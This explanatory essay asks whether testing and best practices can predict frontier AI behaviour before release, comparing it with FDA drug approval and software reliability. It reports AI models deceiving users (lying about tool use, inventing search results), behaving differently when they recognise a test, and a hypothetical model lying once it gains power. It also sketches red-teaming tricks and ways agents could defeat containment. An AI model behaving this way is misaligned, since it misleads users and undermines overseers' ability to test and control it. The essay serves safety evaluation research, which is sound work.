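# Can best practices prevent serious AI incidents? Predictability of AI behaviour compared with drug risk profiling

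## What is being asked, and how AI models and drugs are tested

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for the companies that build them to follow best practices, meaning the testing, safeguards, monitoring and response procedures that people in the field expect of a competent developer. On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a stricter standard. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he said the administration was studying an executive order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released to the public after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States.

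Hassett was responding to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had shown could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and others in the White House resisted his licensing idea, and a lighter order followed. People had drawn the comparison with drugs before that episode and have done so since. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asking Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime", and *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, made the same call in October 2026.

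Hassett's remark assumes that testing can establish, before release, that a model will do no serious harm, and that the FDA establishes this for drugs. The second assumption is wrong. All drugs can have adverse effects, so under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) a company demonstrates safety by showing that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Step 5*, a public guide to monitoring after approval, calls it "impossible" to have complete safety information at the time of approval.

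Taken literally, the drug standard requires less than proof, but it is still demanding because someone has to know roughly which harms to weigh. Carpenter and Ezell argue that for drugs someone usually does; researchers have studied liver damage, for example, for so long that regulators have standard measurements and statistics for it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggests that listing the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance may be intractable.

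### Three questions about predictability

Asking whether a product's behaviour is predictable runs together three questions, and the answers can differ for the same product.

One question is how often known failures will occur, such as a language model confidently stating a falsehood or a medicine causing nausea. To estimate the rate, testers sample cases that resemble real use, count the failures and report the result with a margin of error. Most of the difficulty is in finding cases that resemble real use closely enough.

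Counting failures does little to predict whether unknown kinds will appear, because testers count only what they thought to look for or happened to notice. A wider variety of users and settings helps, as do a way for people to report anything odd and a good theory of how the product works, where one exists.

One question is whether anyone can bound the rate of rare catastrophic failures. This is the problem of tail risk, a harm too rare to appear in ordinary samples but grave when it occurs. Testers may already know the kind of harm but lack assurance that it is rare enough. If a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p of about 3/n. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million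 at the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, and a model that handled ten million requests a day at that rate would still fail about ten times a day.

A developer can sometimes tolerate poor answers to all three questions. If a model has no connection to the controls of a power grid, the developer doesn't need to predict what it would do with them. Some best practices depend on predicting a model's behaviour and others on limiting what it can access, so poor prediction does not undermine them all equally.

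### How a frontier model reaches the public

The developer first trains the model on enormous amounts of text, code and images. An algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that material well. Further training on examples, human ratings and tasks that a computer can score turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. Because nobody programs this behaviour line by line, the developer learns how the model behaves largely by testing it.

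Pre-deployment evaluations are tests run on an AI model before its release. They usually start from threat modelling, which means working out who might use the model to do harm, what harm they might do, and how. Some evaluations then measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. Others examine conduct, such as whether it deceives its user when telling the truth would lower its score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the evaluation of systems separately from the prediction of their downstream impact and from the assessment of loss-of-control risk, which fairly reflects the gap between scoring a model and knowing what will follow from its use.

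Developers run most of these tests themselves, but outsiders run some. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, Federal News Network reported. It had about 30 staff and evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

In red-teaming, testers try to make the model fail. They disguise a forbidden request as fiction, repeat it in different forms over a long conversation, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read during a task. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but it does not show how often the model fails, because red-teamers look for the worst case and do not sample ordinary use. An unsuccessful campaign is harder to interpret, since a more inventive team may find a failure that this one missed.

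Developers then add safeguards, which they often choose based on the test results. These include training the model to refuse, separate programs that screen requests and answers, limits on the tools the model can operate, and checks on who has an account. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) describes three leading developers that strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, although the tests had not shown that the models could do this.

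The developer may then release the model in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of technology companies. According to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*, the company's reason was that the model could identify and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities. Drug trials also give a product to few people at first, but they do so to learn how it affects those people, whereas Anthropic was worried that some customers might use the model to harm others.

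Developers monitor a model after release. Automated systems search for signs of misuse, users send complaints, and staff investigate incidents. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can retrain it, tighten a filter or switch it off, but one that has published the weights can't do this to the copies already on other people's machines.

The term best practices usually covers most of this sequence: evaluation, red-teaming, safeguards, monitoring, and incident reporting and response. The basic choices in training tend to fall outside it, and developers decide on staged release case by case. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, along with the advice to layer several approaches. Companies set out their own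 versions in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risk as their models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In the US government, CAISI's formal tasks include "best practice development".

Developers layer safeguards so that one can stop attacks that another misses. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But if any trick that gets past the first also gets past the second, the second adds nothing.

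### How a drug reaches patients

A drug company goes through a longer sequence, and a regulator can stop it along the way. Under this system, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may continue. The typical figures below are from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, except for the length of the laboratory stage, which is from Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*.

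| Stage | People taking the drug | Typical length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | None | 2 to 6.5 years | Chemical properties, effects and toxicity in living organisms |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and acute side effects |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More safety data, and questions for Phase III |
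| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and most of the safety data |
| Phase IV | Several thousand | After approval | Safety in ordinary use, including rare effects |

Before the first human dose, the company must send the FDA its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plan. The agency has 30 days to review them. It can impose a clinical hold if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, though it seldom does. In Phase I, researchers adjust the dose based on the animal results. Most subjects are healthy, but cancer drugs are given to patients with that type of cancer. Phase II trials enrol people with the disease but are too small to show whether the drug benefits them. Phase III trials are large and long enough to have some chance of catching less common side effects, and they normally compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

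The company submits all this in an application to sell the drug. The FDA reviews the drug's safety and effectiveness in its proposed use, the proposed labelling and the quality of manufacturing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

For a long time, the FDA's default was to require two well-controlled trials to show that a drug is effective. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued in June, explains how companies can rely on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads it as making that the new default. The confirmatory evidence could come from related trials, other drugs of the same class or knowledge of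 how the drug works. A second trial also provides side-effect data from more patients, so the change could reduce the safety data, although the FDA may still ask for more trials where safety is in doubt.

The FDA decides whether to approve a drug by weighing its benefits and risks in a particular setting. Under its benefit-risk guidance, the agency accepts greater risk where patients have no other treatment, and less where good alternatives exist or where healthy people will take the drug to prevent illness. For some products it also counts harm to people other than the intended patients, such as those who misuse a painkiller without a prescription or swallow it by accident. The FDA acknowledges in the guidance that some uncertainty is inevitable at this point, for example about how often rare serious adverse events occur, which is again the problem of tail risk. It can respond by narrowing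 the approved use, adding warnings, restricting distribution or ordering further studies.

Approval therefore starts another round of data collection. Phase IV studies look for rare effects and long-term risks. NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety* explains that they enroll patients according to the drug's approved uses, without the stricter entry rules of earlier trials. Post-market surveillance, also called pharmacovigilance for drugs, runs alongside these studies and is the search for harms after a product is on sale. It covers effects that the trials were poorly suited to find, such as interactions with other drugs and with food, harm from years of use, and misuse.

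Much of this depends on adverse event reports. An adverse event is any harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse drug reaction is harm that the drug did cause, and the FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* warns against treating every event as a reaction. If a patient takes a new pill and has a heart attack a week later, that is an adverse event, but finding out whether the pill caused it takes further work. The FDA has handled about six million reports a year across all its products. On 11 March 2026 it launched a single system to replace seven databases, without changing what companies have to report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Another system, Sentinel, searches insurance claims and health records covering more than 300 million people, so it can find patterns that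 doctors haven't reported. If the evidence suggests that a drug caused the harm, the FDA can change the label, warn the public, require new studies or, rarely, ask the company to withdraw the product.

### What a risk profile contains

These stages produce a risk profile, which lists the drug's known harms with their frequency, severity and the conditions under which they occur. If a drug causes dizziness, a prescriber needs to know how many patients become dizzy, how badly, at what dose, and whether age or another medicine makes it worse.

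Prescribers get the profile from the drug's label, a long document with a structure set by US regulations. The regulations, officially published online in the eCFR, place a boxed warning near the top, followed later by contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug), warnings and precautions, adverse reactions and drug interactions. A typical table of adverse reactions gives the percentage of trial patients who had each one. In training slides, the FDA tells companies to group different names for the same phenomenon, since splitting one effect among several names can hide it.

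The company drafts the label, and the FDA reviews it with the rest of the application. Later changes generally need the agency's approval too, and new findings from surveillance can force them. Europe's risk management plans for new medicines record identified risks, potential risks and, unlike a plain list of side effects, missing information, such as the absence of data on pregnant women.

Pharmacologists sort side effects into two broad types. Type A reactions follow from what the drug does and increase with the dose. Warfarin, for example, prevents blood clots by interfering with coagulation, and too much of it causes bleeding. This risk is predictable from the mechanism, and doctors manage it by measuring how fast a patient's blood clots and adjusting the dose.

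Type B, or idiosyncratic, reactions depend on some peculiarity of the patient, often in the immune system, and usually cannot be predicted from the drug's known pharmacology. For example, penicillin kills bacteria by disrupting the construction of their cell walls, which human cells do not have. That mechanism gives no reason to expect a normal dose to cause anaphylaxis, a sudden allergic reaction that can kill, in a small minority of patients.

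The uncertainty about a Type A reaction is mostly how often it will happen and at what dose. A Type B reaction may be a kind of failure nobody knew about when a drug first causes it. Even after doctors have recognised it, its frequency can be hard to estimate, because few patients are susceptible and they are often hard to tell apart from other patients. A Phase III trial with 3,000 participants may include none of them.

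## What theory says about characterising behaviour before release

When n independent trials of a product produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, the trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and the left-hand side is very close to −np when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

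If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular reaction and a million people later take the drug, about 1,000 of them could have the reaction without contradicting the trial. Similarly, if a developer runs a million test conversations with a model and sees no serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million. If users then hold a billion conversations, up to about 3,000 failures would be compatible with the clean test. In general, the largest number of failures compatible with a clean test is about three times the number of later uses divided by the number of tests.

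These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a test of this size can easily miss a real danger. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. About 100 such failures would then follow in a billion conversations. The developer would need about 30 million test conversations to have a 95% chance of catching this failure.

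*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Its forecasting method draws more information from a small test by estimating how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, instead of marking a single answer as good or bad. Larger samples can also miss rare behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past conversations through unreleased models and set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, which would be 30,000 cases in a billion.

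### When a clean test means less than it seems

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions in the test match conditions in use, and that the tester would recognise a failure. AI developers can easily violate all three assumptions.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times with small changes in wording. If a failure depends on the scenario and not on the wording, the million conversations amount to about 1,000 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises from three in a million to three in 1,000. Developers often use another program to grade the answers, and if it detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

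Matching the conditions of use is harder, partly because some users are trying to make the model fail. A prompt that would appear once in ten million ordinary conversations can appear thousands of times a day after someone posts it on a forum. The developer cannot work out from the rate in ordinary use how long an attacker will need to find such a prompt.

Giving a model new tools changes what it reads and what harm its mistakes can do. A model that passed its tests as a chat assistant will read messages from strangers once it is connected to an inbox, and an error that would have misinformed a user may instead delete that user's files. After a model is retrained, the old test results describe the previous version. If a model can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently there, its behaviour in tests will differ from its behaviour in use even when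 the prompts look alike.

Drug trials don't fully match ordinary care either, because patients there are often older or sicker than trial subjects and take other medicines. But the molecule doesn't change from year to year, and few people other than those who abuse a drug look for the circumstances in which it does the most damage.

Engineers can load a beam with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold under less. This kind of inference mostly fails for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that software lacks this continuity because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. A program that survives a hard test may therefore still fail an easier one. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Type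 A drug reactions behave more like the beam, because they grow with the dose.

### What engineers learned from safety-critical software

Testing for very rare failures is an old problem in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

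Widely used products need very low failure rates because they have so many opportunities to fail. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait in their example falls to 1.3 years. Language models have a similar advantage, because a developer can run many copies in parallel without waiting for users. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made much longer simulated testing feasible for ordinary software too. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up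 reflects real use and whether the method of judging results can be trusted. For frontier models, where a grader has to decide whether a long and subtle answer was harmful, those doubts may already matter more than the number of trials.

In their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). By this formula, after a million conversations without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next million will also have none, and only about one chance in 1,000 that the next billion will have none.

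That result is bleak because it assumes total ignorance at the start. An observer with good reasons to expect reliability can be more confident, but little of that confidence comes from the test. In one example, someone who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours has to more or less believe it before the test begins.

A developer's record is one possible reason to expect its next release to be safe. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer starts from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe releases would give 11/12, leaving a one-in-twelve chance that the next release fails to meet the standard. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and frontier developers release new models largely because they can do things that earlier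 ones could not.

Fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In the tests of one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing lengthened the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. The problem is worse when the fix is retraining a language model, because the same weights serve many unrelated tasks.

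Standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, recommend stricter engineering practices for more critical software. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini thought this a reasonable way to try to build good systems. But following the practices does not guarantee extreme reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the practices improve the chances of achieving it. Anyone who infers low risk from a frontier developer's compliance with best practices needs evidence of how much those practices reduce risk.

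A system may be reliable even if nobody can demonstrate its reliability beforehand. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The limits on demonstrating reliability also vary from system to system. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. Where they cannot, Littlewood and Strigini suggested either not deploying the system or openly setting a less demanding target, at least at first. They considered the second option a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and thought technical evidence should not be stretched to justify it.

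### Arguments that prediction is impossible

The limits above result largely from limited time and money, but some theorists argue that prediction fails for reasons no amount of testing could overcome.

One such argument comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to whether a program will cause harm.

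Their proof supposes that there is a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and input and correctly answers whether running them will harm people. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. The harm-checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so the harm-checker cannot exist. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world.

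*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objected that engineers need to know only about the program they are building, so they do not need a checker that works for every program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER added that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and could write its code to be easier to verify. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining powerful AI, describes the proof as applying "only for arbitrary programs".

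The proof also concerns a checker that never approves a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. A checker that is allowed to reject harmless programs is easy to write, because it can reject everything. A more useful one might approve only programs that cannot connect to a network, and so reject some that would have used the connection harmlessly. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero.

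For today's language models, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. A model that writes one reply of limited length always stops, so in principle a tester could find out how it responds to a given prompt by running it, repeatedly if the answers vary. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 100 fragments long. The halting problem applies again if the model can write and run its own programs without a time limit, which is a good reason to set one.

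Designing for verification works better for some parts of an AI system than for others. Engineers can state precisely that a program must never write outside a certain folder and then try to prove it, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does no harm" to check billions of learned weights against. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may leave out something that matters. CSER conceded that complex programs can have unintended consequences and may be hard to predict in practice.

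In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that a person who could predict all of the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the premise that the system is smarter.

This argument covers less than its title suggests. It concerns systems smarter than any person, and a less intelligent person could still predict such a system's actions by running an identical copy on the same input. More importantly, safety seldom requires an exact forecast. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win and that it would not move a rook diagonally, because the rules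 forbid it. He accepts that statistical prediction remains possible, and cites physicists who found that some processes are predictable at a coarser scale even though nobody can calculate their details in advance. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan challenges statistical prediction itself in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He argues that a language model can face endless situations, of which researchers can observe only a few. Infinitely many accounts of what the model has learned will fit those observations. In his example, one model has learned to tell people the truth, and another has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. The two models behave identically until that moment. The date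 has passed, but the example works with any later one.

Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle in the twentieth century with an invented colour, "grue". In one version, an object is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not show that emeralds first examined after that date will be green.

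The puzzle also applies to drugs. "This drug does not damage the liver" and "this drug does not damage the liver until 2040" fit every trial so far equally well. Pharmacologists ignore the second hypothesis because nothing in chemistry suggests that a molecule could respond to the date. This reason is weaker for language models, which can often find out the date and pick up clues about whether anyone is checking their work. So Arvan has identified a possibility that is more serious for AI than for drugs, but has not shown that it is likely.

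He argues from the infinite number of misaligned goals that fit any set of safety tests. By his own account, infinitely many aligned goals fit them too. Counting goals cannot show which kind a model has, because training does not pick goals at random from all the possible ones. Researchers need evidence about what training tends to produce, both from many models and from work on their internal mechanisms. That evidence is also finite and falls short of proof, like the evidence about emeralds.

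Arvan proposes treating AI as societies treat people, with policing, deterrence and social incentives. This also relies on induction. If limited evidence could not support any conclusion about how a model will behave, there would be no reason to expect deterrence to work on it.

How well testing can predict a model's failures depends on whether it fails by accident or misbehaves when it sees an opportunity. Sampling finds accidental failures roughly in proportion to how often they occur, but a model that misbehaves only when it has real power could pass any number of tests in which it has none. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, incoherence, as opposed to systematic error, accounts for a larger share of frontier reasoning models' errors. This is mildly encouraging for testers, though even a small share of systematic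 errors could include the worst failures.

### Harms without known probabilities

The discussion so far has assumed that testers know which failure they are counting. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. Carpenter and Ezell list the second, known as Knightian uncertainty, among the reasons FDA-style approval would be a poor fit for frontier AI.

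The chance that a pill causes nausea is a risk in Knight's sense, because researchers can give the pill to many people and count how many feel sick. The chance that a new model will help a terrorist group carry out a biological attack is much closer to Knightian uncertainty. Testers can measure whether the model gives useful instructions, but the probability of an attack also depends on who tries, what else they know and whether the police find them, and there are too few similar cases to calculate it from. An expert can still estimate the probability, but the estimate will depend heavily on judgement.

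Bounding the risk is even harder when nobody can list the possible outcomes. If graders found no problems in a million conversations but looked only for abuse and dangerous instructions, they may have missed a thousand cases of a new form of manipulation. The rule of three gives no upper limit on the rate of a harm that nobody counted.

Drug researchers face a milder form of this problem because they usually know roughly which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell observe that required tests also make those harms more likely to be frequent enough for ordinary statistics to work. Even an unexpected reaction occurs in the body, where doctors already know how to look for liver failure or an abnormal heartbeat. A general-purpose model can do harm through software, markets or other people's decisions, and no routine test covers all of these.

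People can still make sensible decisions without probabilities. A company that doesn't know how likely an AI agent is to misuse a payment system can compare the worst that could happen if the agent had full access to the company's accounts or only a small prepaid balance.

### Limiting damage without predicting the failure

Preventing harm from an unpredictable AI system often doesn't require knowing the particular failure in advance. A $500 spending limit caps what an agent can spend, whether it misreads an invoice, falls for a scam or does something nobody has imagined. The limit holds even if failure is certain. Drug researchers rely on the same principle when they give a new compound to a few dozen people before giving it to thousands, so that an unforeseen reaction injures fewer people.

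Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair its software. It can give the agent a copy of the code on an isolated computer, withhold the passwords to its live systems, and keep backups to undo any changes. The company can take these precautions without predicting which mistake the agent will make, but it has to be right about what the agent can reach. An engineer may have left a working password in the copied files, or the agent may be able to erase the backups. The isolation software may also have a flaw, which is a bigger concern with a model as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos.

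Containment still requires prediction, but of a smaller and more familiar object. Engineers can inspect, attack and sometimes prove the claim that "the agent cannot connect to the internet", unlike the claim that "the agent will never do anything harmful". The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended this kind of precision because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful.

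People can also defeat containment. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that a system restricted to answering questions could still manipulate the people it talks to. In the software example, isolating the agent achieves very little if an employee pastes its code into the live system without checking it.

Barriers that look separate may also fail together. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, having separate teams write versions of a program improved reliability much less than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for everyone. Two AI safety filters trained on similar examples could easily share a weakness too, while a filter and a spending limit have less in common.

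Limiting an agent's access also makes it less useful. An agent without internet access cannot book a flight, so a company that wants it to do so has to accept some of the danger. Rollback can undo only some actions. It can restore a deleted file, but it cannot recall an email or reverse the disclosure of a trade secret to a competitor.

These methods help least when the model's answer is itself the hazard. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, the user has the information as soon as the text appears, and isolating the model from other computers does not prevent this. The developer can restrict who has access, but it still depends on refusals and filters for the users it admits. It must again rely on testing to find out how often those safeguards fail.

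## Experiments that forecast how often a model will misbehave

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how a new model will behave by having it answer messages that people sent to an earlier model. They call this deployment simulation. A drug company cannot similarly give a new medicine to last year's patients and see how they would have fared. The OpenAI team published its forecasts alongside the rates of misbehaviour that followed, so the study is a fairly direct test of whether a developer can predict how a model will behave in use.

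### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
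4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grading model, which then labels the replies. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast, and they freeze it.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the results.

The messages are real, so the mix of topics matches ordinary use and the model gets fewer clues that someone is testing it. Researchers also don't have to think of every failure in advance and write prompts to provoke it.

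The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team left out use by business customers, use through outside software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so its main results do not cover them.

The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search. The team also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after the fact.

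A forecast is useful only if it improves on what the developer could have predicted without it, so the team compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test for forbidden content, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was the assumption that each rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

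The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. When the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. With the deception categories included, it got the direction right for about 84% of changes of that size.

Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties in which neither the old model nor the new one produced any extremist content, so the test showed no direction of change. Including smaller changes narrows the gap to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

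The forecast rates were often close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, from the most accurate forecast to the least.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
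|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would roughly triple, which would have been valuable to anyone deciding whether to release the model. The forecast for calculator hacking, the team's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, would have misled them. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was about 21 times too low.

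Across the three models the team made forecasts for, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the rates ranged from about one to several hundred in 100,000, so anyone who knew roughly which failures were common would also have achieved a high correlation.

The simulation did not beat the harder standard of assuming no change. The team had registered a scoring rule in advance that rated each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Calculator hacking accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the shortfall, and without it the two methods would have scored almost the same.

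The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. If the simulation shows a rate doubling, these results don't make it easy to tell whether the new model is really worse or the simulation is off.

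### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The model and the mix of messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the conditions of the simulation. The team could then compare this run with the original, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to see how much error came from changes in what people asked.

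Differences between the test conditions and real use caused most of the largest errors. If the team had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been only about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, future forecasts should be considerably better, and the 21-fold error was an engineering mistake rather than evidence that models are inherently hard to predict.

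Changes in what people asked mattered less, but the models were successive versions in one series and were used for similar things. The team also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The team concluded that using only the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

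Every number in the study also depends on the grader. To recognise some kinds of deception, the grader has to find evidence in the model's written reasoning, for example that the model knew a claim was false. If later models show less of their reasoning in writing, the measured rate of deception could fall while the real rate stays the same. Comparing the forecast with real use would not reveal this, because the same grader produces both numbers.

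### Which forecasts came before release

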